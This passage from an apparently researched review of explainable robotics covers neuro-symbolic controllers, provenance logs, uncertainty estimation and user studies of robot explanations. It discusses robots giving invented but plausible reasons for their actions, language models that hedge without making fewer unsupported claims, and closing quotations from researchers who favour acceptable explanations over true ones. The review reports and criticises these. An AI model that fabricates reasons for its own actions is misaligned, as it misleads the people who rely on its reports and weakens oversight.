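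Zhu and colleagues measured how often the steps matched events in a simulator. When the robot moved on to a new step, the simulator confirmed that the old one was complete within the next three short bursts of movement in 68.2% of cases, compared with 23.2% without the symbolic check. Even with the check, a robot that announced each completed step would have made many unconfirmed claims. At the end of an episode, the robot's current step was within one step of its real progress 87.4% of the time, but an error of one step is substantial in a three-step plan.

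The added structure improved performance. After training on only five demonstrations of each task, NS-VLA succeeded in 76.5% of simulated trials, compared with 71.2% for the same controller without that structure. On long tasks, NS-VLA succeeded in 42.0% of trials and the plain controller in 29.3%. On a real arm, NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and the plain controller in 40.

In one published example, the robot's behaviour does not match its plan. Someone rewords the bowl instruction and asks the robot to make sure the drawer is closed. The grammar does not capture this request and produces a plan with only two steps, picking up the bowl and placing it. The robot still completes the task, including closing the drawer. The controller had the full instruction and presumably followed it, but no step in the plan explains why the robot closed the drawer.

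### Does the text control the movement?

Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that the text of a step, as in the drawer example, may affect the arm's training more than its later behaviour. In three training runs with different random seeds, NS-VLA averaged 45.3% success on long tasks and the plain controller 29.5%. But when they removed the part of a trained system that supplies and tracks the plan, success fell only from 40.6% to 38.0%, a difference of 13 episodes out of 500.

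The displayed step could therefore be correct most of the time and still have little effect on how the arm moves. This evidence is indirect, because two systems can succeed equally often while moving differently. A better test would put the arm in the same position several times, give it the right step, the wrong step or no step, and compare the movements.

The same test applies to models that generate reasons for their own actions. Some vision-language-action models produce text before the robot moves, which might say that the red cup is nearer and so the robot will pick it up. The network could have arrived at the movement without using that text, even though the text looks like a trace.

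An experimenter can change "red" to "blue" in the sentence, leave the camera image alone and let the model continue. If the arm still goes to the red cup, the sentence probably did not determine the target. The experimenter also needs to test a rewording that keeps the meaning, since any change to the input can disturb a neural network. Suppose the arm changes its target in 70 of 100 trials after the colour change and in 10 of 100 after the rewording. The sentence then influences the arm's choice of target, although changing the colour had no effect in 30 trials.

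Passing this test would show that the model used the sentence, but not why the model wrote it. If the red cup was actually farther away, the explanation would still be faithful to what caused the movement, even though it described the kitchen incorrectly.

Researchers can run a similar experiment on the numbers inside the network. They look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies some behaviour, such as moving slowly, and then strengthen or weaken it. If the arm slows whenever they strengthen the pattern, the pattern can influence speed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it covers only one of a great many influences, and the intervention can easily push the network into a state it would never reach by itself. To explain why the arm slowed near a child, researchers would need to show that the pattern was active at that moment and that the arm would not have slowed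 without it.

### Automata learned from demonstrations

In NS-VLA, people wrote the grammar and chose the seven kinds of step. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents ENAP, a method that instead extracts the steps from demonstrations. It produces an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows showing how the robot can move between them.

ENAP first groups similar observations and treats each group as a symbol. A neural network summarises the history of symbols and actions up to each moment, and moments with similar histories become one state. Each transition between states stores the average action taken there in the demonstrations. When the robot runs, it looks up this average action, and a second neural network adds a correction to produce the precise movement.

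ENAP worked well with little training data. On a simulated peg-insertion task, it succeeded 63.2% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the best other method trained on the same demonstrations. On three real tasks, it succeeded in 88% to 94% of trials, compared with 59% to 76% for a large vision-language-action model. The reported percentages are consistent with only 17 trials per task, so the exact margins are uncertain.

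With the automaton, the robot can explain some things that it couldn't with an ordinary neural policy. When the robot fails to align a Lego brick, the automaton stays in the "Align" state and the robot tries again. The robot could tell a person that it is repeating the alignment because what it sees does not yet match the next state.

A language model generated names such as "Hold" from representative images, so a name may not fit every moment that ENAP assigned to the state. The states also depend on the network that processes the images. Pan and colleagues report that different networks led to different automata for the same task, and they judge an automaton by how well the resulting policy performs. An automaton is therefore one useful way to divide up a task, and people may well divide it differently.

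An automaton extracted from a model doesn't necessarily describe how that model makes decisions. Pan and colleagues extracted one from the internal activity of FLOWER, an existing vision-language-action model, and made it part of a new system. On a fixed sequence of five tasks, the new system completed all five 96.8% of the time, compared with 90.6% for FLOWER. The two systems therefore sometimes behaved differently.

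Besides adjusting the movement, the correction network can influence what the robot does next. In one Lego task, the automaton has a state from which the robot can continue in two ways, depending on where the brick started. Pan and colleagues explain that the correction network implicitly guides the choice. It produces a precise movement, the movement changes what the camera sees, and the new image fits only one of the two branches. A person could use the automaton to see that the robot had two options and which one it took. To learn why it took that one, she would need an explanation of the correction network, which the automaton does not provide.

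## How a robot can report what it cannot explain

If someone asks ENAP's robot why it took one branch of its automaton instead of the other, it should report that it has no explanation. To determine when that is the case, the robot needs certain records.

### Three answers to the same question

Suppose a learned policy controls more of the search for Danny's keys than it did in the demonstration. The reasoner decides to search all five zones of the apartment, and the policy decides which zone to visit next and how to get there. The robot finds the keys in the bedroom, which it searched last. Danny asks, "Why did you search the bedroom last?"

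The robot could invent a reason: "You last saw your keys in the entryway, so I started there and left the bedroom until the end." Danny did say that, and the robot did start in the entryway. But the policy in this example receives only camera images and a map, so Danny's remark can't have affected the search order. A language model asked to explain the search from the robot's logs could easily give this answer, because it fits everything in the logs.

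The robot could also answer without mentioning the gap: "My plan was to search every zone, and the bedroom was one of them." This is true and faithful to the reasoner, but it explains only why the robot searched the bedroom at all. Danny might assume that the plan also set the order of the search.

An honest answer would be: "I planned to search all five zones, but the plan didn't set the order. A learned navigation policy chose the order from camera images and a map, and I can't explain why it left the bedroom until last. In tests, the policy reached every zone in 94 of 100 apartments. Most of its failures involved half-closed doors."

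This answer is less satisfying than the invented one, but more useful to Danny. He learns that the order had nothing to do with what he told the robot, so next time he can ask it to start in the bedroom. The robot could also stop after the second sentence and give the test results only if he wants them.

If the bedroom door was half closed, Danny will probably think that was the reason. He may be right, but the tests show only that the policy has trouble with half-closed doors, not that this one affected the search. When the robot mentions doors, it should add that it doesn't know whether this one mattered. An engineer could find out more by rerunning the policy in a simulator with the door open and checking whether it searches the bedroom earlier.

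### The records behind an honest answer

To give the honest answer, the robot needs a provenance record, which is a log of which module produced each belief and each action. Part of the record for Danny's search might look like this:

```
time    belief or action            produced by           using
10:02   search all five zones       reasoner              Danny's request, search plan
10:03   go to the entryway          navigation policy 7   camera images, map
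10:21   go to the bedroom           navigation policy 7   camera images, map
10:24   there are keys on the bed   object detector 3     camera image 5112
10:24   these are Danny's keys      reasoner              detected features, description
```

The explanation program also needs a rule that it may give reasons from the knowledge base only for the reasoner's outputs. The policy produced "go to the bedroom", so the program has to name the policy and state that no reason is available for the choice. If the reasoner had limited the policy's options, for example by ruling out the balcony, the program could also mention that limit.

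Each part of the honest answer depends on a different record:

| Part of the answer | Record it requires |
|---|---|
| The plan didn't set the order | The reasoner's trace |
| A learned policy chose the order | The provenance record |
| It used camera images and a map | A description of the policy's inputs |
| It reached every zone in 94 of 100 apartments | Test results for the same version of the policy |
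| Most failures involved half-closed doors | An analysis of the failed tests |

This scheme is a synthesis of ideas from separate projects, and the systems below implement only parts of it.

*JARVIS* (2026) describes an agent that designs, builds and tests circuit boards. Before it takes an action with an uncertain result, such as moving its arm, it has to write down its goal, exact plan, expected result and condition for stopping, along with the state of the workbench. The software that carries out actions won't run the plan until all of this is in place. Afterwards, the agent records the outcome, which can be "unverified". Every fact it stores is labelled with its source, such as a particular measurement or a page of a manual. Writing the goal first prevents the agent from adjusting it to fit the result, which is a common way of inventing reasons, but it doesn't prove that the stated goal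 produced the plan.

*CoreSense* (2026) presents a system that stores each decision with the past episodes it used, the claims it selected, codes for its reasons, and hashes of its inputs and settings. A hash is a short code computed from data that almost certainly changes if the data changes, so an investigator can check that they have the same inputs the robot had. But the system neither generates movements nor sends commands to hardware, which *CoreSense* says makes its decisions open to inspection. The records would therefore not help answer Danny's question.

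The most detailed proposal is TRACE, which *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) tests on a simulated warehouse robot. TRACE makes a record of every decision, ten times a second. In one example, the robot stops because a worker is 1.5 metres away and the estimated collision risk is 0.70. According to the record, the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least two metres away, and would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2. The record also links the decision to the laser scan through each intermediate step, including the classification of a cluster of points as a pedestrian. If a neural network made that classification, the record would identify the scan but not explain the label.

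Temel reports that an independent engineer could reconstruct 98.1% of 500 decisions, but no engineer tried. The measure checks only whether the log contains the action, the alternatives and a rationale, so a robot that logged invented rationales could get a perfect score. Temel programmed the simulation to cut off 2% of the rationales and to run out of time on 2.5% of the conditions for alternative actions. These rates alone would leave about 22 of the 500 records incomplete, and Temel reports 23, so the result mostly reflects the chosen failure rates. The count of 23 is also hard to reconcile with the reported 98.1%, since it would leave only 95.4% of the records complete.

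Temel estimates that full records take up 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes per robot per day, and suggests keeping every detail for 24 hours, then only summaries of routine decisions. If Danny asked about the bedroom two days later, the robot might have to answer that it no longer has the record, which doesn't mean it never had a reason.

A robot with a complete record may still be unable to use it to answer questions. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) describes a service robot that logs what it did and why, but whose developers have to look up the answers themselves. A second system, which controls simulated search-and-rescue drones, retrieves the answers automatically. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* considers both systems' explanations reliable because they come directly from the system's planner or logs.

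### Coverage depends on what counts as a decision

Coverage is the share of an agent's decisions for which it can give a faithful explanation:

```
coverage = decisions with a faithful explanation ÷ all decisions counted
```

Coverage depends heavily on what counts as a decision. In the example, the reasoner made five decisions, one to search each zone, and the robot can explain all of them. If an evaluator counts only decisions about which zones to search, coverage is 5 out of 5, or 100%. Suppose the policy made another 195 decisions about the order of the zones and the route between them. If the evaluator counts every decision about where to go, the same robot with the same explanations has coverage of 5 out of 200, or 2.5%.

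A designer could also raise coverage without the robot explaining anything new. If the designer logged each of the reasoner's five decisions as 20 small steps, the robot could explain 100 decisions out of 295, and coverage would rise from 2.5% to about 34%.

A coverage figure therefore means little unless the evaluator says what was counted. For a household robot, the evaluator might do best to count the questions people ask. If Danny's family asked 40 questions in a month and the robot could answer 26 of them faithfully, its coverage would be 65%. This figure would also depend on the family, because people who watch the robot move would probably ask more about its route than people who are out all day.

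A robot that can explain only 2.5% of its decisions and reports that it can't explain the rest is less misleading than one that explains half of them and makes up reasons for the other half. An evaluator should therefore count made-up reasons separately from the share of decisions a robot can explain.

### Missing facts and missing reasons

HARMONIC's robots can already recognise one kind of ignorance, the lack of information that a plan requires. OntoAgent checks a plan's preconditions before the robots act, which is why they asked Danny about his keys and Daniel about the thermostat.

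This works because the plan specifies which facts are necessary, so OntoAgent can detect when one is missing. The plan doesn't list the policy's reason for visiting the bedroom last. OntoAgent could therefore find every precondition met and start the search with no indication that part of it would be unexplainable.

*Metacognition in Content-Centric Computational Cognitive (C4) Modeling*, by Nirenburg, McShane and Oruganti, describes a more flexible version of these checks. If information would take too much computation to obtain, the agent can decide without it and lower its confidence. It then judges whether it understands the situation well enough to act. An agent that logged this could usefully tell a person that it had decided without checking something, though it would still be reporting a missing fact.

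They also write that people can inspect the output of every module in their systems in readable form. For a navigation policy, the output is a movement. Danny already knows how the robot moved and wants to know why it moved that way.

Oruganti and colleagues tested whether language models check for missing facts as OntoAgent does. In the overheating-engine scenario, they replaced OntoAgent with each of six models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) and kept the rest of the robot the same. Each model did five trials using only its own knowledge and five in which it could also look up an English version of OntoAgent's procedures, making 30 trials in each condition. The procedures require the robot to know what an object looks like and where it is before taking any physical action.

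| | OntoAgent (reference) | Models alone | Models with the procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking the necessary facts | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Made up features of the thermostat | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Suggested causes before reading the service log | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Unsupported claims per trial | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Chose the SEARCH command | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

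The procedures helped a lot, but not reliably. Haiku 4.5 improved the most on every measure, while the larger Gemini 3 Pro looked up the procedures but didn't improve. Opus 4.6 looked up the procedure for fetching objects in 80% of its trials but didn't follow it in any of them.

The most important result for honest reporting is that, with the procedures, the models expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis in 93% of trials, up from 43%, but made about as many unsupported claims as before. A robot that reports uncertainty may therefore have learned to use cautious wording without checking whether its claims are supported.

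Oruganti and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the architecture of language models and that systems like OntoAgent should keep authority over decisions. The experiment gives only limited support for this. The other systems were judged against OntoAgent's behaviour, so its perfect scores were partly guaranteed. Some of the measures also favour its style. For example, reading the service log before suggesting a cause counted against the models, though a good mechanic might well do the same.

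The study also tested only one scenario. The statistical tests treat the 30 trials in each condition as independent, although they came from six models set to give the most predictable output. Newer models have since come out and may do better. The paper's closing discussion refers to a system that checks preconditions in 60% of trials, but in the results the models acted too early in 60% of trials with the procedures.

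The experiment didn't test whether any system could recognise a missing reason. Nobody asked OntoAgent or the models why the tactical layer took a particular path through the stores, so OntoAgent's perfect scores aren't evidence that it could have answered.

### Asking for help when uncertain

Other researchers have tried to make robots recognise when they are likely to be wrong. The best-known method is KnowNo, which *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced for robots that plan with a language model.

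In KnowNo's example, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not on the list. The model gives each option a probability. These probabilities can be badly wrong, so KnowNo adjusts for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide which options the robot should keep.

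The researchers first collect 400 scenarios and label the correct option in each. If they want the robot to succeed 85% of the time, the basic calculation is:

```
score = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the correct option
q     = the 341st smallest of the 400 scores
keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q
```

The number 341 is 85% of 401, rounded up. If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so there is at least an 85% chance that the robot keeps the correct option. (Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold so that they can reuse the same 400 scenarios.)

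Suppose *q* is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks the person to choose. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.9, the robot keeps only that option and goes ahead.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It asked for help in 67% of trials. However, it completed the task in only 76%, because a robot with a correct plan can still misperceive or drop an object. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, the robot can carry out the chosen action and the person answers truthfully.

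Later methods address some of these limits. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a learned policy proposes several movements. A second model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes those results in words and compares them with the instruction. If several movements fit, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and correct the movement. The paper reports a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that select movements without calibration.

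This robot can tell a person why it asked for help, for example because none of its proposed movements seemed likely to get a block into a hole. That is a faithful account of the request if the log contains the predictions, but it doesn't explain why the policy failed to propose a better movement.

KnowNo can't be applied directly to a vision-language-action model, which produces a long series of small motor commands rather than choosing from a few written options. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) instead trained a small network to recognise patterns of uncertainty in these commands. The version trained on step-by-step labels asked for help at about 47% of steps in failed attempts and 5% in successful ones. A simpler method based on conformal prediction asked at about 12% of steps in failed attempts and 3% in successful ones.

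*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) uses two scores. One predicts how far each proposed movement departs from what an expert would do, and the robot takes the movement with the lowest score. The other measures how unusual the policy's internal state is compared with its state in successful runs. The robot could use these scores to report honestly that it chose a movement because it had the lowest predicted deviation, or that it paused because its policy's internal state was unusual. It still couldn't say why the policy proposed those movements or what was unusual about the scene. *SentryVLA* also limits its statistical guarantee to conditions like those in its calibration data, so the guarantee may not hold in a very different room.

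These methods measure a robot's uncertainty about an action, but none of them explains why it chose that action. If the navigation policy had been 99% confident about leaving the bedroom until last, the robot would have had no reason to ask for help, and Danny would still not know why it chose that order.

High uncertainty needn't mean there is a problem either. Yuan and colleagues point out that a policy can be unsure how to grasp a cup simply because several ways would work well.

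The same uncertainty can also have different causes. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in KnowNo, the model was biased towards options labelled D and E, regardless of what they contained. KnowNo still met its target because the robot asked for help more often, in 86% of cases. But a question about two bowls could then come from the model's bias towards certain letters rather than from uncertainty about the bowls.

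*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) argues that robots should keep track of where uncertainty comes from instead of reducing it to a single confidence score. A robot should ask if it is unsure what the person wants, and look again if it is unsure whether an action worked. Several modules may also agree because they all rely on the same misidentified object, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A provenance record could reveal this by showing that they used the same detection.

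Researchers can also train a robot to ask less often. *CoFineLLM* (2025) does this by fine-tuning the planning model so that conformal prediction leaves fewer options. This saves people time, but it doesn't make the robot better at explaining what it does.

### When an admission of ignorance is false

A robot's "I don't know" can be false. The one mistake that HEXAR's selector made is an example. The robot was supposed to deliver a book to the living room, but its plan left out the step of going there. When asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?", it replied, "I do not have enough information to answer this question."

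The selector had sent the question to the navigation explainer, whose logs presumably contained nothing about a trip the robot never attempted. The planning explainer had access to the faulty plan and could probably have answered. So the reply was true of the navigation explainer but false of the robot as a whole. A person who heard it might give up on a question the robot could answer, or blame the navigation system for a planning mistake.

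This happened only once in 180 explanations, but a robot that more often says it doesn't know would have more chances to make the same mistake. To help prevent this, the robot could consult its other explainers when the first one has no answer. It would be better not to consult all of them for every question, because Love and colleagues found that doing so added many false statements. The robot could also say specifically that its navigation logs don't show why it stayed out of the living room, so that the person knows the answer might be somewhere else.

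A robot could also blame a neural network for a choice that the robot could explain. In the original search for Danny's keys, the strategic layer gave the entryway priority because of what he had said. If the robot had answered that a learned policy chose the order, it would have sounded modest but been wrong. Companies might find such answers convenient, because blaming a network is less embarrassing than admitting that an engineer put the rooms in the wrong order. The explanation program should therefore need evidence from the provenance record before it attributes a choice to a policy, just as it does before it gives a reason from the knowledge base.

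### People misreport their reasons too

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people most often chose the one on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that position had mattered, nearly all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour by working out a plausible cause, much as an observer would. The invented answer about the bedroom was produced in the same way.

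Other psychologists thought this conclusion went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the useful question is when people have access to their reasons, not whether they ever do. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report much more accurately on what they are attending to at the time, for example by thinking aloud as they solve a problem, than on something they have to reconstruct later or never paid attention to.

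It seems fair to expect robots to be more honest than people, because engineers can decide what a robot records and later compare its explanations with the record, which nobody could do with the shoppers. The debate suggests that a robot should store its reasons as it acts, as *JARVIS* requires, instead of working them out when somebody asks.

### What standards and laws require robots to record

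In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka propose that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and information about the robot's internal state so that investigators could find out what happened in an accident. Luckcuck and colleagues compare their Central Executive to this recorder because it also collects all the robot's information in one place. Love and colleagues cite the proposal in support of logging sensing, movement and decisions continuously, since nobody can predict which details a later explanation will need.

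IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets out levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. A manufacturer can use it to specify how much each group should be able to find out. This is useful here because Danny and an accident investigator need different records.

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, is binding but narrower. It requires manufacturers of certain machines that can operate with some autonomy to make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems. The data must remain available for a year, but its purpose is to show national authorities that the machine complies with the regulation. Danny couldn't use this rule to find out why the robot searched his bedroom last, and the order of a search for keys would rarely be a safety-related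 decision anyway.

The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs that can be used to trace how they worked. Temel presents TRACE as a way to meet this requirement and treats workplace robots in general as high-risk, although under the Act that depends on what the AI does in the product. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A manufacturer could probably meet such a logging requirement by recording what a neural policy received, what it produced and which version was running. Those are most of the records Danny's robot would need to admit that it could not give him a reason, but the requirement would not oblige the robot to admit this.

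## How partial explanations affect the people who rely on them

If no rule requires a robot to indicate what it can't explain, manufacturers will probably have it give whichever kind of answer customers like best. Experiments on how people respond to robots' explanations suggest which kind that would be, and give some reasons to worry about it.

### A robot that opens medicine bottles

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment with a hybrid robot that opened medicine bottles. Some bottles had safety caps that a person has to push or pinch while twisting. Video doesn't show how hard a hand is pushing, so the researchers recorded 64 demonstrations with a glove containing force sensors.

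The robot learned two models from these recordings. One is a symbolic grammar of the task, which specifies how actions such as grasping, pushing, twisting and pulling can follow one another. The other is a neural network that predicts the next action from the forces on the gripper. A planner picks the action that is most likely given both models. The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times, and the combined models succeeded significantly more often than either model alone.

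The researchers then divided 150 people into five groups of 30. Everyone watched two videos of the robot with the same bottle, one in which it succeeded and one in which it failed. Four of the groups also saw some kind of explanation. People rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new attempt with no explanation and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

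| Explanation shown with the videos | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Steps from the grammar, shown live | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces on the gripper, shown live | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Both live displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Written summary at the end | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Trust was significantly higher in the two groups that saw the grammar than in the group that saw no explanation. This evidence is not very strong, because five groups allow ten comparisons, and none of the differences in trust would remain significant after a strict correction for that many. The better predictions of the two grammar groups would still be significant.

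Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot that best build trust need not be the parts that contribute most to its performance. Their results support a weaker conclusion, that the touch model improved the robot's performance but showing it to people made little difference to their trust. Used alone, the grammar and the touch model opened bottles about equally often, although the touch model did better on the hardest cap, which the robot had to pinch. People who saw only the forces did not give significantly different ratings from those who saw only the grammar.

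The most interesting comparison for partial explanations is between the second and fourth rows of the table. Assuming that the robot in the videos used both models, people who saw only the grammar got no information about the learned half of the system. They still trusted the robot as much as people who saw both halves, and they predicted its actions equally well. This is reassuring if a person only needs to know what the robot will do next, but less so if she needs to know when the touch model is likely to fail, because people's trust was no lower when they hadn't seen that model.

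The ratings don't show whether a trust score of 82 was too high. Every group saw the robot succeed once and fail once, so the explanations raised trust even though the robot didn't succeed more often. The explanations may have given people good reasons for more confidence, for example by helping them understand the failure better, or the display may only have made the robot look more rational.

The written summary, by contrast, improved people's predictions but not their trust. Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate predictions as a second measure of trust, on the grounds that people trust machines they can predict. But someone who accurately predicts that a robot is about to fail would be right not to trust it.

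Later work gives reasons to be careful with ratings like these. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had people supervise a robot in a dual-task experiment and measured their trust with more than a survey. Explanations affected trust at first, but after several trials the people who had received them trusted the robot no more than those who hadn't. The survey answers also didn't show the changes in people's trust. A single rating given after two videos may therefore indicate little about how much someone trusts a robot after living with it for a year.

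### When people want an explanation

Edmonds and colleagues gave people explanations without finding out whether they wanted any. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 people watched 16 videos of seven kinds of situation, including successes, errors and tasks the robot could not do. An explanation of why something happened was among the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded. Other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, were useful in far fewer situations. The researchers found no significant correlations between these preferences and personal factors, such as a person's general attitude to robots.

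*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* reports a survey of 33 students and staff from academic institutions. They read short descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. In one, a person asks the robot to put the cups from the table in the dishwasher, but the robot first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

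Each one-point increase in surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. The paper describes this as more than three times as likely to want one, but odds and probabilities are different. If the researchers' equation used surprise ratings from 1 to 5, it predicts that about 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation, compared with 71% of those who gave a rating of 2 and 89% of those who gave a 3. The estimate uses 120 answers from only 33 people, so it is probably less precise than it looks.

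This supports the assumption that people mostly ask about unusual behaviour, which is where surrogate models can be least accurate.

People in the survey also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness:

| What the explanation contained | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that mattered for the action | 4.38 |
| The same circumstances and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
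| An extensive list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of the robot's intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

In the dishwasher example, the relevant circumstance was that the robot can't open the door while holding things. The person already knew it was cleaning the kitchen, so repeating that would not have helped.

These preferences create a problem for a robot with an explanation gap. When Danny asked why the robot searched the bedroom last, it could have truthfully answered that its plan covered every zone. But that answer gives only the overall goal, and people found such explanations almost useless. The invented answer, that Danny had last seen his keys in the entryway, has the form that people rated highest. A company that chose explanations by their ratings could therefore prefer the false one. The survey can't show whether people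 would have noticed it was false, because it asked only how useful each explanation was.

None of the six kinds of explanation included a statement that a reason was missing. A seventh, such as "A learned policy chose this order and I can't explain why", would be easy to add. Its ratings could show whether people dislike it as much as they disliked the statement of the goal, or value finding out that their own instructions had made no difference.

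*Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) reports that people wanted a robot to explain its movements as well as its failure. They watched videos of a Baxter robot that a person had asked to hand over a cup, and did not know that the cup was slightly out of reach. The researchers made six versions, varying how much the robot's movements revealed about the problem and whether it shook its head. In every version, people thought the robot should explain itself. They wanted to know why it had failed, why it had disobeyed when it shook its head without moving its arm, and why it kept moving its arm.

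The question about the arm supports both sides of the argument. People asked about a movement, which counts against leaving movement out altogether. But they wanted to know what the robot was trying to do, and a list of joint angles would not have answered that. The robot could explain this easily if its planner had commanded it to keep reaching. If a learned policy had produced the repeated movements, the only goal the robot could report might be the original command to pick up the cup.

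### Whether it helps to know how the robot works

A designer can teach people how the robot works in general instead of explaining one action at a time. In an online study, Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020) examined how explaining technical concepts to people changes their understanding of a robot. They argue that a mistaken idea of how the robot works is one of the main sources of confusion.

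*Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency* (Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2021) followed this by testing what people could do with such knowledge. The researchers designed a simple control system for the test. It starts an action when certain conditions hold, such as a person being visible, and runs only one action at a time. They left out a more capable planner because they thought it would make errors too hard for non-experts to trace.

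Each of 81 people had 30 minutes to teach a simulated robot where three areas of an apartment were. They had to move a figure into the robot's view, give a command, lead the robot to each area and tell it that they had arrived. Everyone first watched a roughly eight-minute video explaining the system. About half then built the robot's sequence of actions themselves in a guided tutorial, while the rest watched a video of the steps. Half of each group also had a live display of what the robot was sensing and which action it had chosen.

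Building the sequence improved people's scores on a test about the architecture, and people who scored higher were significantly more successful at teaching the robot. But people took the test after the task, so some may have scored well because they had succeeded and seen more of the system working. The link between knowledge and success is therefore only weak evidence that teaching people the architecture makes them better at working with a robot.

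The robot's live display left out detail in a sensible way. It showed whether the robot could see a person, but not how the software had worked this out. The researchers reasoned that non-experts would find the processing hard to understand and could do nothing about an error in it. People did need to know that the robot lost sight of them if they moved too far away, because they could correct that by moving closer, even without knowing why the detector has that range.

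*What you need to know about a learning robot* (2023) recommends explaining only the parts of the architecture that a person has misunderstood or doesn't know about. This saves time, but the designer first has to find out which parts those are. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot's plan controls its path has no particular reason to ask about the navigation policy.

Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues also report that seeing the robot as humanlike may make people less successful. Explaining a robot's behavior in terms of what it wants and believes is convenient, and accurate enough for a BDI agent, but it could lead people to expect the robot to have a human's eyesight and common sense as well.

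### Warning people before something goes wrong

A robot that explains itself accurately will sometimes have to warn people that it may fail. LeMasurier (2024) found some evidence that such warnings don't put people off. The experiment compared a robot that explained failures after detecting them with one that predicted problems and explained them in advance. People trusted the second robot more, considered it more intelligent and found its explanations easier to understand and better timed.

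The result for early warnings may not carry over to cases where a robot admits that it can't give a reason for what it did. A robot that predicts a problem and can say what it is looks competent, and the warning gives people time to help. Saying "I can't explain why I went that way" after the event doesn't make the robot look competent or give people time to help.

Higher trust isn't always the right aim. Suppose a robot brings someone 100 objects and 20 of them are wrong. If she trusts it completely, she checks nothing and accepts all 20 mistakes. If the robot says it is unsure about 30 objects, including 15 of the wrong ones, she can check those 30 and catch 15 mistakes. She might then give the robot a lower trust rating, although she is using it much better. If the warnings make her so nervous that she checks all 100 objects, she catches every mistake but makes 80 unnecessary checks, and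 she might give the same trust rating as if she had checked only the 30.

The benefit also depends on the robot expressing doubt about the objects it is likely to get wrong. If it expressed doubt about 30 objects at random, she would find only about six mistakes among them. Language models carry this risk, since those that Oruganti and colleagues tested learned to express more uncertainty without making fewer unsupported claims.

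To find out whether stated limits help, researchers would need to include cases in which the robot is wrong. They could give one group the invented reason, another the vague but true one, and a third the admission that a learned policy made the choice. They would record how many mistakes each group caught, how much time it spent checking correct results, and what it told the robot to do next. They could also collect trust ratings, but these shouldn't decide which answer is best.

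### Is a plausible account enough?

One defense of partial explanations is that a robot may leave out what its users don't want to know. Nirenburg and colleagues use this argument to justify leaving motor control unexplained. Love and colleagues also allow for such omissions in HEXAR, where a module doesn't need an explainer if nobody needs it explained. They suggest that designers can work with users to find out what needs explaining.

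The other claim is that a robot may give a reason that isn't the real one. According to *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), Ehsan and colleagues made a version of this claim in earlier work, where they held that everyday users should get a justification in ordinary language that fits the situation rather than an account of the agent's true decision process. Sheh and Monteath are more explicit in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, which they posted in February 2026 but, judging by its description of current research, seem to have written several years earlier. When a service robot has surprised someone, they think it may be better to choose an explanation the person is "more likely to understand or accept over what is true". They require only that the explanation plausibly accounts for the robot's behaviour in the situations where people are likely to see it.

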